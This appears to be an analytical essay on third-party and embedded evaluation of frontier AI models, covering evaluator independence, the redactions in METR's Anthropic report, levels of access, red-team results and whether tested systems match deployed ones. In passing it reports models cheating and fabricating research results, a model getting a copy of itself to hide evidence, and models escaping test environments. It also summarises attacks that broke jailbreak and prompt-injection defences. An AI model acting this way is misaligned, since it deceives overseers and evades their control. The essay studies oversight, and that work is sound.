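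The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. A company that copied only the central fund or only the re-checks might get much less of the benefit.

Gujarat's pollution-auditing system is also hard to copy for AI testing. Chimney emissions have a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so a second visit can show that the first reading was false. But if one red team finds a jailbreak and another does not, the second team may have been unlucky. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a few organisations can test the most capable models, each specialising in different risks. The plants in Gujarat also cleaned up partly because a regulator read the reports and could punish the plants, whereas most AI evaluators have no such authority behind them.

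The incentives also differ. The Gujarat auditors earned their living from fees, and few people outside the regulator would read their reports. METR takes no fees and publishes under its own name for a critical audience, so it has more to lose from a false report. The rate of false reporting in Gujarat therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in AI testing.

A central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to transfer. Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should receive fair pay, as they would in an established industry. The Gujarat results are compatible with that view, since the truthful auditors were also paid professionals. The reform changed who chose them and where their fee came from.

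In the arrangement with the largest sum on offer so far, the developer chose its partner directly. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled system of funding. The arrangement would be much more like Gujarat's if several developers paid similar sums into a common pool and somebody else chose the testers.

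### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models from outside the company, and developers often approved what the evaluators published, as OpenAI did with METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments, which would give outside evaluators employee-like access. These assessments also changed the rules on publication.

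Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had started working inside the company, an arrangement it compared to that of the examiners who work inside large banks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) calls them independent in its headline. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

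OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The specific terms vary a good deal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models might work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

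That rule on conversations gives OpenAI considerable influence. Employees often know about problems that no document records, and an evaluator who hears about one in conversation needs the company's sign-off or separate proof to use it. The rule is reasonable in that casual remarks can be wrong. Apollo is allowed to disclose refusals, but readers will learn from them only that something is missing.

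Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, though the public will not. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This is a useful safeguard because people other than the managers under review will see the evidence, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

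METR has more freedom over method in its OpenAI assessment. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has the least independent role of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. The work may be very useful, but it should not count as an outside check.

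Critics quickly pointed out that these terms fall short of employee-like access, and Transluce says the same about its own pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

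*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter terms. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the developer would have only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would state whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. The developer would have to give reasons for refusing a request for information, and serious disagreements would go to its board or, if the board could not resolve them, to a government body. The autumn agreements include several of these terms, but in Transluce's case OpenAI alone decides whether to grant further access. Transluce's remedy is to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

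The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements point by point and more easily spot a developer that offers unusually poor terms. However, the forum cannot make developers accept the conditions. It relies on evaluators to turn down work that does not meet them, which is hard for organisations that need access.

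### The report that Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of a developer's power to redact. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

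METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate. METR based this estimate partly on benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and partly on evidence it saw inside the company.

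METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers must now rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

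Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He defended them for much the same reason, adding that the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

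Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it concerns both commerce and safety, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. It also shows why a ban on redacting unfavourable findings offers limited protection. Evidence about how a company is speeding up its research may be embarrassing as well as confidential and useful to competitors, so the company can redact it for a legitimate reason and still benefit from its absence.

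A tester's independence also depends on how the developer's right to redact is worded. Anthropic described its October arrangement as allowing narrow redactions, but for this assessment it had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Readers were protected because METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

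METR's reports are not usually heavily redacted. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no redactions of information important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. When Anthropic published a report in October 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read both the full and public versions and judged the redactions justified on balance. A second outside organisation could review the redactions in METR's November report in the same way, which would restore something like the Gujarat re-check without giving the redacted details to Anthropic's competitors.

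The public learned something from METR's access, even with the redactions. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa reports was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

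### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

A month before the October announcement, Gyges argued that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. An accountant with similar social ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts free tokens that may be worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash does not make it financially independent. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

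Gyges also traces a longer financial connection between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organisation that METR split off from in 2023. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

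The number of staff limits how much METR can examine but does not make it less independent. The point about the RAND connection is a suspicion about motives. The points about social ties and Anthropic's power to end access are better founded, since METR itself disclosed the ties and nobody disputes that Anthropic invited METR in.

METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. It cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. That much outside money makes it easier for METR to stop working with any one company, but donors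 cannot provide access to unreleased models. METR's policy also relies mainly on disclosure, which informs readers of conflicts such as friendships but does not remove their influence.

METR's record offers some evidence against the charge. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines the two had discussed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published in November alongside the redacted assessment. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

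A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish either of these criticisms. Still, METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgment in November that the risk was low, which is the most important judgment. A sympathetic reviewer and a neutral one might both have accepted it. Readers could more easily tell which kind METR was if a team with no social ties to Anthropic reviewed the same evidence.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and legal protection

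Older professions have rules for such conflicts of interest. Under US law, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over the role after five years. Rotation limits how close the partner and the client become, and means a successor will review the earlier work. It also weakens the partner's incentive to keep the client happy, since the job will end anyway. EU rules go partway by requiring banks that test their own defences to bring in outside testers at intervals.

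Rotating evaluators would be slow in AI, because each new team may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. There are also only a few developers, so a tester who leaves one would soon need access from another, and might not want a reputation for being difficult. Rotating individuals within a large evaluator, or bringing in a second organisation every year or so, would keep more of the knowledge than replacing the whole evaluator.

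A cooling-off period bars people from taking certain jobs for a set time. US auditors must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a company they have audited, so that they don't go easy on a future employer. OpenAI's published terms for embedded assessors cover both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property, along with vetting staff and limiting what they take off site. A ban on joining the developer's rivals would serve that purpose, but protecting the evaluation's readers requires a ban on joining the developer itself.

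Both rules have drawbacks for small organisations. People who can evaluate the most capable models are scarce and developers pay them well, so a long ban on joining a developer could deter good recruits. A shorter ban that covered only the companies a person had personally reviewed would deal with the most direct conflict and deter fewer recruits.

Neither rule helps testers who have no agreement with a developer. Their main risk is legal. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that either term, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety research. Many researchers therefore never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several.

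Their safe harbour would have developers publish rules of engagement and promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke them. They also want a way to report flaws anonymously. The promise would most help testers who choose their own questions and have no contract to protect them. These testers are otherwise the most independent. Its weakness is that the developer writes the rules and is the first to judge whether someone broke them. If the protection were written into law, a court would make that judgment, and a company could not withdraw the protection after an embarrassing report.

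## What inside and outside testers can each see and find

A tester can only report on the parts of a system she can reach, even if she is honest and has no ties to the developer. A subscriber who attacks the public product sees its answers, while an employee may also be able to switch off the filters, read the model's reasoning, inspect its weights and ask a colleague how the monitoring works.

### Levels of access

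The table lists levels of access from least to most. The last column gives a claim that a tester can check at that level but not at a lower one.

| Level of access | What the tester gets | A claim she can now check |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What any customer gets, with every safeguard running | A customer can get this harmful answer today |
| Interface without safeguards | A version that lacks some or all of the refusals and filters | The model does not know how to help, as opposed to refusing |
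| Visible reasoning | The raw text a model writes while working towards an answer | The model considered whether it was in a test before it acted |
| Weights and activations | The model's stored numbers, and the values it computes along the way | A little more training would not bring out a hidden ability |
| Documents and staff | Logs, incident reports, policies and the people who wrote them | The company monitors every agent it runs internally |

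Testers using the public product may struggle to tell whether a model is refusing to help or doesn't know how. A developer can resolve this by giving them a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR with GPT-5.6 Sol. But that version can't show whether the public product's filters would stop a customer, so testers need access to both.

A model's raw reasoning can show why it did something. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning included thoughts about the test environment. How far to trust such text depends on how the developer trained the model. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrains from training against the reasoning. A tester can't confirm that by reading the reasoning, and has to take the company's word for it or look at the training records.

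A tester who has a model's weights can train it a little further to see whether an ability appears that ordinary questions did not bring out. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

Access to the weights seems to matter less for finding jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with several methods, including one that uses a model's internals. They consider that method unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on text alone. Knowing how a defence was designed did help them. Their automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge.

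Some questions are about the company more than the model. METR has published proposals for analysing a developer's internal incidents and for judging whether its internal agents could do serious harm undetected. Testers who can only use the model through an interface cannot answer these questions. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

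A failed search for weaknesses is more informative when testers have deep access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a forum post, explains that if testers can't get dangerous help from a model with its filters removed, ordinary users are unlikely to get it with the filters in place. A successful search with deep access is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK institute tested the company's safeguards with account bans switched off and could read the monitoring models' reasoning. Real attackers would have had neither advantage, so some of the weaknesses the institute found would have been much harder for them to find.

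### Why insiders see more and outsiders vary more

Employees get deep access because they need it to build the product. Outsiders get it only if the company decides that the test is worth the risk of a leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a cautious company can interpret it narrowly.

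*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private. A developer that has seen the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score would then mean very little. A tester who works through the developer's interface may reveal each question by asking it. A secure room at the developer's office protects the developer's secrets but may not keep the evaluator's questions private.

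Outsiders' main advantage is that they think differently. People who build a system tend to attack it in the ways they had in mind when they designed it, with tools they already know. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for firms that develop leading models, says developers may lack the data or expertise to test for highly specialised or classified risks.

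Competitions get variety by having many participants. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another that the US centre held with partners including the AI security company Gray Swan. Most contestants have no special access.

Hiring outsiders does not guarantee variety, though. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked the product's safeguards. All of them had taken part in earlier OpenAI red teams, and they tried to score highly on marking schemes based on OpenAI's own threat analysis. They had skills that few employees have, but they mostly searched in areas where OpenAI already expected problems.

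### Do outsiders find what insiders missed?

A fair comparison needs inside and outside testers to examine the same thing. The largest set of paired results comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to turn it against its user. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

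For example, the MetaSecAlign paper introduced a model trained to resist prompt injections and reported that a standard, fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2 percent of the time. In the same setting, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96 percent of the time. They also attacked four filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. They got past the most resistant filter 71 percent of the time and the other three more than 90 percent of the time.

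These results reflect the testers' effort more than who employed them. Designers had mostly relied on fixed lists of old attacks, or on generic automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The designers could have done the same, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that they try, since the person who proposes a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses. But somebody who hopes to publish a working defence has little reason to keep attacking it until it fails, while an outsider does. Most of the attackers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they were outsiders to the defences but worked within the AI industry.

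The type of attacker also mattered. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the several hundred human contestants collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favors the humans, because only one of them had to succeed for a test to count. Even so, a developer that already runs automated searches would probably gain more by bringing in human testers than by hiring a second team that uses a similar program.

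OpenAI's staff and several cybersecurity organisations tested ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product, for prompt injection during its development. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

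At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. Its team, which had expertise in both conventional security and AI agents, then built a complete attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These details come from OpenAI, but NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, confirmed the work and referred readers to the company's account.

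In this case, outsiders found what insiders had missed. Their mix of skills probably explains this better than their access does, since CAISI attacked the product that customers were using. A team of only AI specialists or only penetration testers might have dismissed two ordinary software flaws that it could not exploit.

In the tests of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, access seems to have mattered more. The 16 specialists used an early version of the product's web interface and made 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe. Only 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. On review, OpenAI decided that some of the content was allowed, and in other cases it fixed the problem. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all.

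UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, with OpenAI patching the safeguards between rounds. The testing started on o3, an older model with earlier safeguards, and the seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent too. The institute could read OpenAI's unpublished policy text and its monitors' reasoning, which OpenAI says made weaknesses easier to identify. Over a longer collaboration that also covered GPT-5, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults that a tester who sees only the model can't find, because they lay in how the product was put together and could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any moderation.

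The institute's better results can't be attributed to access alone, because it also had more rounds of testing, different skills and frequent meetings with OpenAI's engineers. Lack of effort by other testers probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns on its biological safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI had already tested and released these models, so its testers may have missed the problem, or the company may have known about it and decided it was tolerable.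 Readers would need to see OpenAI's internal pre-release results to tell which.

OpenAI and the outside tester METR both found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's main contribution was to show how little the usual measurement could be trusted for this model.

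OpenAI's and METR's conclusions about risk sound alike but differ in strength. OpenAI rated Sol below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said it did not believe the model had reached Critical, the more extreme threshold, and it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's statement therefore does not confirm OpenAI's rating.

### Estimating what both teams missed

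If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a third of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

Suppose an internal team finds 20 weaknesses and an outside team finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The internal team found 5 of the outsiders' 15, or one third. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the internal team has found about one third of the total, so the total is about 60. In general, where the teams find a and b weaknesses and have m in common:

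Total ≈ a × b / m = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different weaknesses, which leaves about 30 that nobody has found. Without the calculation, a manager might have assumed from the two long lists that the search was nearly finished.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 3 findings in common, the estimated total would be 100, and with 7 it would be about 43. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate in the example from 60 to 55, with a 95 percent range from the 30 already found to about 83.

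A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the second team is just as likely to find a weakness the first team missed as one it found. Teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones. Their lists then overlap heavily, and the formula overestimates the share of weaknesses they have found.

Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each easy one and a 5 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 16 easy weaknesses and 4 hard ones, or 20 in all. They have about 13 in common (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.05²). The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31 weaknesses in total. The teams have found about 27 different weaknesses between them, so they would conclude that about 4 remain, when there are actually about 73.

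The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when the two teams are similar. If they have opposite specialities, with one looking only for software flaws and the other only for persuasive wording, they may find almost none of the same problems, and the formula will produce a total that is far too high.

The ChatGPT Agent results can't be used in this way. The specialists' 16 submissions, FAR.AI's three partial vulnerabilities and UK AISI's seven universal attacks count different things, and OpenAI doesn't say how many finds the teams had in common. It also kept patching the system between rounds, so the set of vulnerabilities to be found kept changing.

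A developer could fix all of this with little extra effort, since it already receives every team's list. It would have to give the teams the same frozen version, keep them from comparing notes until they had finished, and decide beforehand what counts as one weakness. The result would still be only a count, which ignores severity. One undiscovered way to get instructions for a weapon matters more than thirty undiscovered ways to make a model swear, so developers would need a separate estimate for the serious weaknesses. That estimate would be the least reliable because it would rest on the smallest numbers.

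### Embedded assessments

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that outside evaluators need employee-like access. They have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but the incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

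METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model misbehaved much less, training could have fixed the problem, or the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

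In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written largely at the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues describe further practical benefits of having evaluators work on site. In a supervised office, a developer can let evaluators read sensitive material that it would never send them. If they find something unexpected, they can ask the person who knows about it. They may find a weakness before it causes an incident, and if an incident does happen, they already know the systems and have permission to examine them. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production have long worked on site.

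The first pilots were very small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Finding them so quickly suggests that either the tester was very skilled or few people had looked closely before.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

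Later assessments have been larger. METR's autumn review of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, roughly nine times the effort of the March pilot. But the evaluators still work in small teams inside these companies, whose staff and AI agents produce far more work in a day than the evaluators could read in a month.

Embedded assessments also create risks and extra work for the developer. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or evidence of misconduct that could damage the company's reputation or lead to legal trouble. Employees must spend time answering questions and arranging access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies supervise evaluators and seat them away from unrelated work. Both precautions could make the assessment worse. Engineers with doubts about a system may be less candid if a company supervisor is listening, and evaluators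 who sit apart from everyone will miss casual conversations from which they could have learned where to look.

One proposal is to run assessments continuously, because a developer's systems change so fast that a three-week review may soon be out of date. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and would start with three subjects: monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether the models behave as intended. A permanent team would learn much more than a visiting one, but social ties with the people it reviews could weaken its independence.

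### Complement, replacement and evidence

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work and governance but "do not replace" them. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, apply their own methods, or add skills and staff that the internal team lacks.

The Forum is right on the narrow point. Only internal teams can test a model routinely from its first checkpoints onwards, and they remain after outside testers leave. A company that cut its own testing because METR or UK AISI was coming would lose much more than a visiting team could make up in a few weeks. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards also depended on OpenAI engineers who could build special test versions and repair the safeguards the institute broke.

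However, the Forum represents companies that would rather choose when to invite outsiders, and its report leaves the timing and depth of assessments to them. Internal testing isn't enough on its own, even though outsiders can't replace it. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent and METR's three weeks at Anthropic both turned up weaknesses that internal testing had missed. Both teams were looking for new weaknesses. An outsider who only repeats the developer's tests may catch scoring errors but will miss whatever the tests weren't designed to find. The Forum itself acknowledges that reviewers who only read documents learn how a safeguard is meant to work but see little of how it performs under stress.

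Letting outsiders into a company subjects it to scrutiny only if they use their access to check something. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September 2026 just after leading companies had promised outsiders access to their operations, asks how to make sure that the results are useful. An announcement that six evaluators have desks at a company, or a long list of their access rights, does not by itself give the public any information about the company's models.

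Better access also can't make up for the lack of a clear claim to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science can't yet support. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Without a clear claim to test, even an evaluator with a company badge will probably end up reporting an impression. That impression may be well informed, but readers then have to trust the evaluator much as they previously had to trust the company.

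In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. If an evaluator spends four months inside a company and reports only that its monitoring seemed thorough, few readers could do much with that finding. If she instead reports that she staged 50 harmful actions by internal agents, chosen without the company's knowledge, and that the monitors flagged 41, readers can compare that figure with the company's own claims and with next year's result. She would need deep access to run that test, but the evidence comes from its results, including the 9 actions the monitors missed.

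## Whether the tested model is the model people use

Even a careful test with deep access covers only the system the testers examined, and customers often use a different one. Somebody has to work out whether the result also holds for the product before anyone relies on it.

### What has to match

A test result from a staging system applies to the production system only if every part that affects the tested behaviour is the same in both. Which parts matter depends on the claim. For example, a new filter can change how often a jailbreak works, but not whether the weights contain knowledge of nerve agents.

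Earlier sections explained most of these parts, but not numerical precision or sampling settings. Numerical precision is the number of digits the computer keeps for each weight. Companies often round the weights (quantisation) because a rounded model needs less memory and runs faster. Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's list of likely ones. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often.

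A mismatch can make a test too kind, so that the product looks safer than it is, or too harsh.

| Part | The test is too kind if | The test is too harsh if |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Later training adds abilities or weakens refusals | Later training fixes the fault |
| Numerical precision | The product uses rounded weights that make more mistakes | Testers used rounded weights and the product does not |
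| System prompt | The test prompt asks for caution and the product's prompt does not | The product's prompt contains warnings that the test left out |
| Filters | The product has looser filters | Testers switched the filters off |
| Tools | The product can browse or run code and the tested version could not | Testers gave the model tools that customers lack |
| Sampling settings | Testers saw only the likeliest answer and users see varied ones | Testers used a higher temperature than the product does |
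| Serving software | A fault in the live servers corrupts some answers | A fault in the test setup corrupts them |
| Users | Real attackers are more patient, or use languages nobody tested | Testers knew how the safeguards worked and attackers do not |

Even small differences of this kind can affect behavior. In 2025, a change to the system prompt alone made xAI's chatbot Grok misbehave in public, though its weights were the same as before. Other differences are obvious to the developer but easy for readers to miss. For example, participants in Anthropic's first bounty attacked filters that were far too strict for any real product.

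A test result can still apply to the product when the tested model differs from the one people use. If a model gives no dangerous help even without its filters, the pass still counts because the test was harder than real use. A failure still counts if the test was easier than real use. But passes in easier tests and failures in harder ones may not carry over to the product. Many tests are harder than real use in some ways and easier in others, and then nobody can tell whether the result makes the product look too safe or too dangerous without knowing how much each difference matters.

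### A different checkpoint

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its high score on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score, which ranked second, came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked model to suit human preferences. The released version later placed outside the top 30.

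LMArena measures which answers people like, so this mismatch was more an embarrassment than a safety failure. It would be worse in a test for dangerous abilities, and it can happen even when nobody is trying to make a product look better, because developers keep training a model while outsiders test it.

For example, UK AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. One of the institute's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to compromise. The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to get through a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

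The difference on the first network could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer checkpoint would have at least six of the nine successes about 18 percent of the time. The success on the industrial system is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was more capable. A reader who knew only the product's name would not know which checkpoint's results applied to it.

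### Faults in the live servers

A company can release exactly the weights it tested and still serve a worse model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. Users complained for weeks before the company found the causes.

The first fault began on 5 August, when routing software sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user whose first message was misrouted would probably keep getting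 worse answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

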